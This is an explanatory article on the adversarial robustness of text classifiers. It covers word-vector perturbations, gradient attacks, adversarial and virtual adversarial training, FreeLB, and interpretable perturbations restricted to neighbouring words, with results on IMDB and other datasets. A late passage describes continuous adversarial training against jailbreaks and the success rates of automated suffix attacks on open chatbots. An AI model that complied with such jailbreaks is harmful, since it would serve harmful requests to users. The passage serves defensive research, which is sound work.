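# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers: perturbed word vectors, readable adversarial text and the problem of measurement

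## Text classifiers, word vectors and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters classify emails, and sentiment classifiers sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Large language models can do the same work, but small dedicated models remain in use because they are quick and cheap to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical decision time of half a second to five seconds for a large language model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised one, though the gap depends on hardware and input length.

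Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters the input to cause an error. Spammers have always had a reason to try this, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a survey by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), lists work on the security of simple statistical classifiers from as early as 2004. Most of the current terms come from research on images that began in 2013, and they fit text awkwardly because of how a classifier processes a sentence.

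### From a review to a label

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses the film review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night," which a person immediately recognizes as negative. The paper's classifier first converts each word to an integer using a dictionary of 10,000 words common in such reviews. All words outside the dictionary share one entry.

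The integers assigned to words are arbitrary, so word 812 is no closer in meaning to word 813 than to word 9,000. Each word can instead be written as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the word's place and 0 everywhere else. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) criticizes these vectors for being too long and for offering no natural way to define the similarity of words. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, however similar the words they represent.

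The usual remedy is the word vector, or embedding, a much shorter list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a model learns from text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word vector to the result is the one for "queen". But words with similar vectors can have very different meanings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) that "good" and "bad" can modify the same nouns, so a model trained only to predict words may give them similar vectors. Distance between vectors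 is therefore an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning.

Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word, which turned the ten-word review into a table of ten rows and 128 columns. Their network then went through the rows in order. It was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent neural network, meaning one that keeps a running state and updates it at each word:

$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, x_t, w)$$

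Here $x_t$ is the vector of the $t$-th word, $h_{t-1}$ the state after the previous word, $w$ the network's weights and $\phi$ a fixed non-linear function. An LSTM adds a memory cell to this scheme, with which the network can retain or discard earlier material, so that "wouldn't" can still count when the network arrives at "night". The classifier averaged what it had extracted across the whole review and computed from the average one score $z_k$ for each class. A function known as the softmax turns such scores into probabilities:

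$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the score for "negative" is 2 and the score for "positive" is 0. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12. The loss measures how wrong the model is on this example. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The review is negative, so the loss is 0.13; it would be 2.13 if the correct label were "positive". Training adjusts the weights, and often the word vectors, to reduce the average loss over many labelled examples.

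Most later work uses transformers instead. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the running state and let each position in a text draw directly on the others, using weighted averages whose weights the network computes from the text. BERT is the transformer used most often in research on text classifiers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on labelled examples of each task.

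BERT splits text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. In an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), "scrolling" becomes "scroll" followed by a piece for "ing". For each token, the model adds a vector for the token, a vector for its position and a vector that shows which of two texts it belongs to, since BERT can take texts in pairs. The layers of the network then update each of these vectors using the others. Every input starts with a special marker, whose final vector $C$ serves as a summary of the whole input. A last matrix of weights $W$ turns $C$ into class probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced a modernised version of this type of model, arguing that such models still offer a good trade-off between performance and size in classification.

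The LSTM and BERT both use a lookup table to replace discrete input symbols with vectors, and all the computation after the lookup is smooth.

### The datasets

Five collections of labelled text recur in this research. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with an average length of 239 words. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes them as highly polar, meaning clearly positive or clearly negative. Rotten Tomatoes contains roughly 10,700 snippets about films, which average only 20 words, so a single word has far more influence on the label. AG News, which *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) assembled from the titles and descriptions of news articles, has four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), each with 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items.

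The other two involve pairs of texts. To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) showed crowd workers photo captions and had them write, for each caption, one sentence that must be true of the scene, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. The dataset has 570,152 sentence pairs labeled entailment, neutral or contradiction. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport."

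*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset for machine reading, the task of answering a question from a given passage. It contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to each is a stretch of the passage. For example, when asked what causes precipitation to fall, a model should mark the word "gravity". A model such as BERT treats this as classification by computing, for every token in the passage, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The model has a loss, as a text classifier does, so the methods that follow apply to it too.

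### Gradients, and pictures that look the same

Because the arithmetic after the lookup is smooth, we can calculate the rate at which the loss changes with each number that enters it. The list of these rates is the gradient. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes both gradients. For the ten-word review, the input gradient has 1,280 entries, one for each coordinate of each word vector. An entry's sign shows whether the attacker should raise or lower that coordinate to increase the loss.

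Researchers first used this systematically against deep networks with images, where the input is a list of pixel values. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture $x$, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give $x + r$ that label. The changes they found were barely visible, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The term now covers any input that someone has altered so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed.

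Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. In their best-known illustration, a picture of a panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A classifier has no business responding to differences that fine.

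A linear model can respond strongly to such small changes because it multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, adding $\epsilon$ to inputs with positive weights and subtracting it from those with negative weights raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the sum moves by more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

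### Norm balls and training against the worst case

"Every pixel may move by at most $\epsilon$" is one way to say how much an attacker may change. A norm measures the size of a change $\delta$, and the two norms in common use here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first measures only the largest single change. The second is ordinary distance, and it lets an attacker put all of the allowed change into a few coordinates or spread it over many. All inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form the norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. This ball is an example of a perturbation set, the collection of altered inputs on which a given definition of robustness requires the model to stay correct. For pictures, a small ball is a reasonable but incomplete choice, since everything in it looks like the original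 and therefore has the same correct label.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

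The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ that increases the loss most for a given example and the current weights. The trainer then chooses weights to minimize that loss, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the two steps alternate. The training program takes a batch of examples, attacks each one using the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. It must run the attack afresh on the next batch because the weights have changed. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained in a similar way with their one-step attack, giving equal weight to the original and altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues preferred a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

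If the inner maximum in the formula is small enough for an example, no change in $S$ can make the model misclassify that example. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $S$. Researchers also usually can't compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it with an attack, and an attack that fails may have missed a damaging change.

All of these attacks need the gradient, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. With black-box access, which is more realistic for a commercial spam filter, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can still train a substitute model on the real model's outputs, attack the substitute with full access, and send the resulting inputs to the real model. Papernot and colleagues describe this method for image classifiers. It works because inputs that fool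 one model often fool another.

### Words cannot move a little

In the film review, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to choose a direction for each of the 128 coordinates of "rent", and the step in that direction can be any size. The network can process the new vector, but Papernot and colleagues note that "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite". No word in the dictionary has the new vector, so nobody could type text that would produce it.

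Pixel values are discrete, as words are, with 256 levels in an 8-bit image. But the levels are ordered and evenly spaced, neighbouring levels look alike, and an attacker can round to the nearest one with little effect on the attack. In a vocabulary, by contrast, the nearest word to "rent" is a different word, and the reader will notice the change. A small ball around the vector for "rent" may contain no other word, in which case robustness inside the ball implies nothing about any text a person could write. A ball large enough to include other words may include some that change the classification.

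In one of two responses, Miyato and colleagues kept the gradient, the norm ball and the min-max formula, but added the perturbations to word vectors during training. Since a perturbed vector corresponds to no word, and an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the word vectors, they offered the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not as a defence.

Papernot and colleagues changed the words themselves. Their attack picks a word in the review, takes the signs of the gradient at that position, and searches the dictionary for the word whose vector, minus the current word's vector, has the signs that match most closely. It swaps in that word and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. On the review above, one swap was enough: "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Anyone could type that sentence, but it is not grammatical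 English, and they left grammar and meaning to future work.

Later attacks mostly restrict the swaps to words that some rule counts as similar. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) also covers attacks that alter single characters or whole sentences. With word substitution, the perturbation set is a finite list of texts. If each of the ten words has five permitted substitutes, the review has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million, and finding the inner maximum means searching through them. We cannot use a norm to determine whether every version still deserves the label "negative". A ball of vectors is also a different perturbation set from a list of substitute words, so robustness over one carries over to the other only as far as the two overlap.

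## Perturbing word vectors during training

Miyato and colleagues trained their classifier on each text twice in every step, once with its ordinary word vectors and once with those vectors moved a short distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The second pass roughly doubles the computation per step and adds one setting to tune, $\epsilon$.

### One training step, with numbers

The word vectors need a fixed scale first. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5. A model could multiply all its word vectors by 1,000 and divide the weights that act on them by 1,000. Its predictions would stay the same, but a move of 0.5 would now be negligible. Training would favour this trick, because it lowers the loss on perturbed inputs without changing how the model treats any word. To rule it out, Miyato and colleagues replaced each vector $v_k$ with a normalised one:

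$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the squaring and division apply to each coordinate separately. With words weighted by frequency, every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the size of the raw vectors.

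The normalised vectors of a text, laid end to end, form one long list $s$. Backpropagation gives $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, and the perturbation is

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Suppose $s$ had only two coordinates, with $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The norm of $g$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so $r = 0.5 \times (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4)$. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $3 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.5$. A step of the same length along the first coordinate, $(0.5, 0)$, would raise it by only 1.5, and the step $(0.4, -0.3)$, at a right angle to the gradient, would leave it unchanged. Because the limit is on total length, coordinates that affect the loss more move further. The fast gradient sign method instead limits the largest single change, so it would move both coordinates equally.

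In the IMDB experiments, each word vector had 256 coordinates, so an average review of 239 words gives a list of about 61,000 numbers. An $\epsilon$ of 5 worked well. If that perturbation is spread evenly over the review, each word vector moves by about 0.32, which is about 2% of its typical length of 16 after normalisation.

The model finally learns from both versions, by minimising

$$-\log p(y \mid s; \theta) \; - \; \log p(y \mid s + r; \theta)$$

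averaged over the labelled texts. The training program treats $r$ as a constant while it updates the weights $\theta$.

### Doing without the label

The gradient above requires the correct label $y$, and labels are expensive. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato had earlier developed with other colleagues, uses the model's own prediction in place of the label. It looks for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, then trains the model to change it less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class probabilities:

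$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If a perturbation shifts a prediction from 0.88 negative and 0.12 positive to 0.70 and 0.30, the divergence is 0.09, and nobody needs to know what the reviewer really thought. The extra loss averages this quantity over all texts, labelled or not:

$$L_{\text{v-adv}} = \frac{1}{N'} \sum_{n=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\big[\, p(\cdot \mid s_n; \hat\theta) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid s_n + r_n; \theta) \,\big]$$

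where $N'$ is the number of texts and $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the update leaves alone.

Finding $r_n$ takes an extra step because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed text, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a small random vector $d$, take the gradient of the divergence at $s + d$, and rescale that gradient to length $\epsilon$. This amounts to one round of the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction in which a function curves most sharply.

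The objective encourages stable predictions whether or not they are correct. A model that called every review negative with the same confidence would satisfy it perfectly, so training must also include the ordinary loss on labelled texts.

### What it gained, and how much of that was noise

IMDB also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues first trained their LSTM on the labelled and unlabelled reviews to predict the next word, then trained it to classify. The baseline had the same pretraining, along with dropout on the word vectors, a common technique that sets random coordinates to zero during training. They chose the dropout rate and $\epsilon$ using reviews held back from the training set.

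They also ran two controls that replaced the computed perturbation with random noise, because they thought people often mistook adversarial training for training on noisy examples.

| Addition to the baseline | Reviews used for the extra loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 7.39% |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% |
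| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 6.09% |

On 25,000 test reviews, the drop in error rate from 7.39% to 5.91% means about 370 fewer mistakes. The controls, which used noise instead, show that most of the gain from both methods depended on choosing the direction of the perturbation. Adversarial training lowered the error rate by 1.18 points, while noise on the same labelled reviews lowered it by 0.19. Virtual adversarial training lowered it by 1.48 points and noise by 0.61, so training for consistent predictions on unlabelled reviews helps somewhat whatever the direction of the perturbation.

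Noise is weak because the input has so many dimensions. In two dimensions, a random step has a good chance of pointing roughly along the gradient. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random step and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a list of 61,000 numbers that is 0.004, so the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient, like $(0.4, -0.3)$ in the small example. It changes the loss about 250 times less than an adversarial step of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

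Results on other datasets were mostly similar, with smaller gains. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, adversarial training lowered the error from 0.90% to 0.79%, virtual adversarial training to 0.76% and noise to 0.85%. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, virtual adversarial training on its own raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, although adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues had added nearly eight million unlabelled Amazon reviews to the small labelled Rotten Tomatoes set. They suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on labelled text, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

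A later experiment supports that suspicion. In *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) found that adding unlabelled IMDB reviews improved accuracy up to about 25,000 reviews, the size of the labelled set, after which accuracy fell sharply. Their LSTM was not pretrained as a language model and had a baseline error of 6.43%. Using only the labelled reviews, adversarial training reduced this to 5.96% and virtual adversarial training to 5.98%, so it made no practical difference whether the label or the model's own prediction guided the perturbation. The virtual method's advantage is that it can also use unlabelled text. With unlabelled reviews it reached 5.52%, and 4.32% when combined with adversarial training and a further loss that rewards confident predictions. But the unlabelled reviews included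 those of the test set, without their labels, so these two error rates are probably lower than the same methods would achieve on reviews not used in training. Training the combination took about 15 hours, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

Sachan and colleagues left out the normalisation because it lowered accuracy in their first trials. Miyato and colleagues' baseline also did slightly better without it, with an error rate of 7.33%. Normalisation prevents a model from enlarging its word vectors to make the perturbations matter less, but a model that starts from pretrained vectors and trains for a few passes over the data may have little opportunity to do this.

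### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Training also changed the word vectors. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", as expected after training on next-word prediction. It was the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. The cosine distance between the two words, which depends on the angle between their vectors, grew from 0.36 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 under random noise. "Good" also fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Even "good" and "great", which is much stronger praise, moved somewhat apart, with "good" dropping from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great".

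They attribute this to the training penalising any arrangement in which a small step can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If "good" and "bad" lie close together, a perturbation can move one most of the way to the other, and the model can only keep its loss low by moving them apart. But ordinary training can also separate such words to some extent. When Sachan and colleagues fine-tuned their vectors on IMDB with the plain loss alone, "bad" disappeared from the ten nearest neighbours of "good".

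### A regulariser, not a defence

Regularisation is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data, so that it does better on new data. All the error rates above are evidence of regularisation, because they were measured on unaltered reviews. Accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after someone has tried to alter them, would be evidence of a defence, but Miyato and colleagues did not report it. They wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

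The distances between word vectors suggest that they were right to be careful. After training, the nearest neighbours of "great" lay at cosine distances of 0.16 or more. Two vectors of length 16 at that cosine distance are about 9 apart, whereas the perturbation to a whole review was limited to 5 during training. By this rough estimate, replacing "great" with even its closest neighbour takes the text outside the ball on which the model trained, and an attacker may replace a dozen words.

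The two aims also call for different choices of $\epsilon$. Someone building a defence picks a radius that covers the expected attack and accepts some loss of accuracy. For images that loss can be large. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) cited drops of as much as 10% and 15% on two standard image collections, and found it surprising that text models improved instead. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Miyato and colleagues chose the $\epsilon$ that gave the best accuracy on held-back reviews, which would have ruled out a radius that hurt accuracy.

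Other researchers later restricted the perturbations to directions that lead to actual words, so that people can read the perturbations. Zhu and colleagues still allowed perturbations in any direction within a set distance of the original vectors, and adapted the method to transformers.

### FreeLB: several steps for each update

A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear inside the ball. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues preferred for images, takes $K$ smaller steps instead, but each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weights change only once, at the end. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for the input can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, but the standard method uses only the last weight gradient. Two earlier methods,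 FreeAT and YOPO, had already made use of the others.

FreeLB builds on those methods. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ of the token vectors. At each step it computes both gradients, adds the one for the weights to a running average, and moves the perturbation uphill:

$$\delta_t = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left( \delta_{t-1} + \alpha \, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|} \right)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the perturbation, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the operation that returns a perturbation to the ball of radius $\epsilon$ if it has left it. After $K$ steps the program updates the weights once, using the averaged gradient. The effect is that of a batch $K$ times as large, in which each text appears at several points on the way from a random start to a bad case. That large batch comes free in comparison with projected gradient descent, not in comparison with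 ordinary training: with three steps, FreeLB still costs about three times as much per update.

FreeLB perturbs only the token vectors, not the position vectors that BERT adds to them. It also keeps the same dropout pattern for all $K$ steps, because a new random pattern at each step would slightly change the network being attacked. Reusing the pattern raised accuracy on RTE, a small entailment dataset, from 87.1% to 88.1%.

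Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on GLUE, a benchmark of nine tasks in understanding English, including sentiment, paraphrase and entailment. In their 2019 results, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT's smaller version from 78.3 to 79.4. Scores rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, an entailment task, and from 52.1 to 54.5 on a test of grammatical acceptability, but sentiment hardly changed (93.5 to 93.6) and the score on one paraphrase task fell. The overall gain was modest, and it was smaller still for RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type, which went from 88.5 to 88.8.

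Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the models had become more stable. They used 2,000 gradient steps to search the neighbourhood of each text for the perturbation that raised the loss most. On all three datasets they examined, the typical rise was smaller after FreeLB than after ordinary fine-tuning, by about 40% on RTE and more than 75% on the grammar task. They described their adversary as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can reach points that no word occupies, but this holds only for replacement words that lie inside the ball of allowed perturbations. Their test measured robustness to vector perturbation, and they ran no attack on the text itself, although others, including the developers of the FreeLB++ variant, later did.

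### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) applied the original one-step recipe to three kinds of model that score texts. Retrievers search a large collection for relevant passages, rerankers put the results in order, and reward models grade a chatbot's answers during its training. For each kind, they started from a random point in the ball, took one gradient step, and trained on the sum of the clean and perturbed losses. The average score rose from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers, and stayed at 63.3 for reward models. The retriever is a BERT model, and its gain is the same size as the one Zhu and colleagues obtained with BERT. Training on the perturbations gave only weak protection against changed words.

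FreeLB is now one option among several. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small multilingual transformer to judge whether an argument is logically valid when some of its premises are irrelevant. Adding FreeLB to one combination of losses raised the competition score from 45.0 to 57.5. Accuracy rose less, from 97.9% to 99.5%, because the score magnifies small differences. They then got the same score with a loss that penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions for a simple argument and for a reworded version of it. This resembles virtual adversarial training, except that the altered input is real text. It also needs less computation than FreeLB, which passes each input through the network several times. They left FreeLB out of the final system because it was not part of their best results.

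Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, where they compared FreeLB with their own defence. FreeLB raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on unaltered text in all four of their tasks, from 51.8% to 76.3% on fact verification but only from 44.0% to 46.8% on questions that need several facts. The rise of about 25 points on fact verification is far larger than the other results, and a weak baseline may explain some of it. The results were uneven when they changed words in the test questions.

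The common method for chatbots is NEFTune (noisy embedding fine-tuning), which adds random noise to the word vectors instead of using the gradient to choose the perturbation, so it needs no second pass. It is applied during instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns from examples of requests and good answers. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) repeats the result that made the method popular, a rise from 29.8% to 64.7% for Llama-2-7B on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers. This result seems to contradict the finding that noise is a weak regulariser. But *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) notes that NEFTune brought no gains on the OpenLLM benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so the large gain may depend on how AlpacaEval judges answers.

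Some developers now perturb vectors to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. This is the biggest departure from the technique's original purpose. Training on real jailbreaks is slow because finding each one requires a search through combinations of words. Continuous adversarial training replaces that search with a few gradient steps on the vectors of a harmful prompt, and trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. A second loss, on ordinary requests with no perturbation, is supposed to keep the model useful.

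Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, measured how this training affected the robustness and helpfulness of six open models from 2023 and 2024. On Mistral-7B, an automated attack that appends a string of tokens to the prompt succeeded 74.6% of the time before the training and 7.4% after it. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, against a fixed older model, fell from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell less, from 91% to 77%, but the same attack still succeeded 20.6% of the time, down from 71.2%. All six models became less helpful. The earlier work improved accuracy by perturbing the same kind of text used to test the model, whereas here the perturbations apply only to harmful prompts.

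Fu and Wang also tried to explain why perturbed vectors should protect against real text at all. They studied a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from $N$ examples in its input, $M$ of which an attacker may move by up to $\rho$. They proved that its error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\Big(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big) \, \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

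plus a constant. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that turns inputs into vectors, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers this ceiling, though a lower ceiling does not prove a lower error. The formula also contains the loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed by normalising. If all the singular values grow tenfold, their fourth powers grow by a factor of 10,000, and $\epsilon^4$ no longer makes any difference.

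Their remedy, a penalty on uneven singular values, helped some models and hurt others. Mistral's win rate recovered from 16% to 29% at similar robustness, while Llama-3.1-8B's dropped from 46% to 30%. They also weighted the loss on harmful prompts at 0.1 in their version and 0.5 in the original, so the lighter weight may explain part of the recovery.

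## Restricting perturbations so that they can be read as words

Vector perturbations can improve a classifier, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose the worst step for a review moves the vector for "film" slightly in a 256-dimensional space. The developer knows that this step raises the loss, but not which change of wording would do the same. In 2018 and 2019, two groups tried to solve this problem by allowing only steps related to actual words, and both called the results interpretable.

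"Interpretable" can mean at least three things here. A perturbation is *decodable* if some rule turns it into word replacements. The decoded text is *fluent* if it reads like something a person might write. It is *explanatory* if a reader can learn from it why the model made its prediction, which requires at least that the model respond to the text as it did to the perturbed vectors.

We can decode any perturbation by looking up the vocabulary word closest to its direction, so decoding alone doesn't show that the word explains the perturbation. Even when a vector decodes into a clear sentence, that sentence may have no bearing on how the vector affects the model.

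### Steps towards neighbouring words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, modified the unrestricted method of Miyato and colleagues and called their version iAdvT-Text. Let $w^{(t)}$ be the vector of the word at position $t$ and $w_k$ the vector of the $k$-th word in the vocabulary. The direction from one to the other is

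$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|_2}.$$

The division gives every direction a length of 1, so a distant word counts no more than a close one. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r(\alpha^{(t)}) = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}$$

The attacker now chooses the weights $\alpha$ instead of choosing the perturbation itself. As before, one gradient step is enough, but the gradient is taken over the weights:

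$$\alpha^{(t)} = \epsilon \, \frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^{(t)} = \nabla_{\alpha^{(t)}} L$$

$g$ is the list of these gradients for all positions in the text, so $\epsilon$ limits the weights of the whole text together. If the weights start at zero, each entry of $g^{(t)}$ is, by the chain rule, the dot product of $d_k^{(t)}$ with the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vector at position $t$. Each weight therefore measures how fast the loss rises as that vector starts to move towards word $k$.

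In the earlier example, a single word has gradient $(3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. If the word has two neighbours, in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the dot products are 3 and 4, the weights are 0.3 and 0.4, and the perturbation is $(0.3, 0.4)$, the same as without the restriction. Sato and colleagues decode the perturbation as the neighbour with the largest weight, here the one in the direction $(0, 1)$, which leaves out the movement of 0.3 toward the other neighbour. If the first neighbour were in the direction $(-1, 0)$ instead, its weight would be $-0.3$ and the perturbation would still be $(0.3, 0.4)$, but the word would be moving away from that neighbour.

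In two dimensions, two neighbours cover every direction, so the restriction has no effect. It matters in practice because Sato and colleagues used word vectors with 256 coordinates and only ten neighbours per word. They kept the number small because directions between all pairs of words would be too many to compute, and they argued that distant words are nearly unrelated anyway. Ten directions span at most ten of the 256 dimensions. If the gradient were unrelated to the neighbours, its projection onto those dimensions would have only about $\sqrt{10/256}$, or 20%, of its length, so a restricted step would raise the loss much less than an unrestricted step of the same length. This may be why they used an $\epsilon$ of 15 for their method and 5 for the unrestricted one.

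### What the restriction cost

Sato and colleagues expected their method to make classifiers less accurate because it removes most of the attacker's freedom. They reimplemented the unrestricted method, ran both on the same pretrained LSTM, and were surprised by the error rates. Elec contains reviews of electronic products, and RCV1 contains news stories sorted by topic.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Any direction | Directions to neighbours |
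|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

On IMDB the two methods effectively tie, differing by ten reviews out of 25,000. On Rotten Tomatoes the restricted method's error is 1.6 points lower, but that is only 17 of the 1,066 test snippets. The RCV1 result is stronger, with more than 400 fewer mistakes among about 50,000 stories, though Sato and colleagues warn that their baseline there was slightly weak. On DBpedia the restricted method did worse than no adversarial training. Sato and colleagues also tested finding grammatical errors in learners' English, where the two methods scored 42.26 and 42.28, against 39.21 for the baseline (higher is better).

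They suggest that the directions of actual words carry useful information for generalisation. The evidence for this is thin, because two implementations of the same method can differ by more than the two methods do. Virtual adversarial training raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes to 19.1% in the work of Miyato and colleagues, but lowered it to 14.26% in the reimplementation by Sato and colleagues. Restricting the directions took it to 14.12%. It is safer to conclude that the restriction increases the error little or not at all on most of these datasets.

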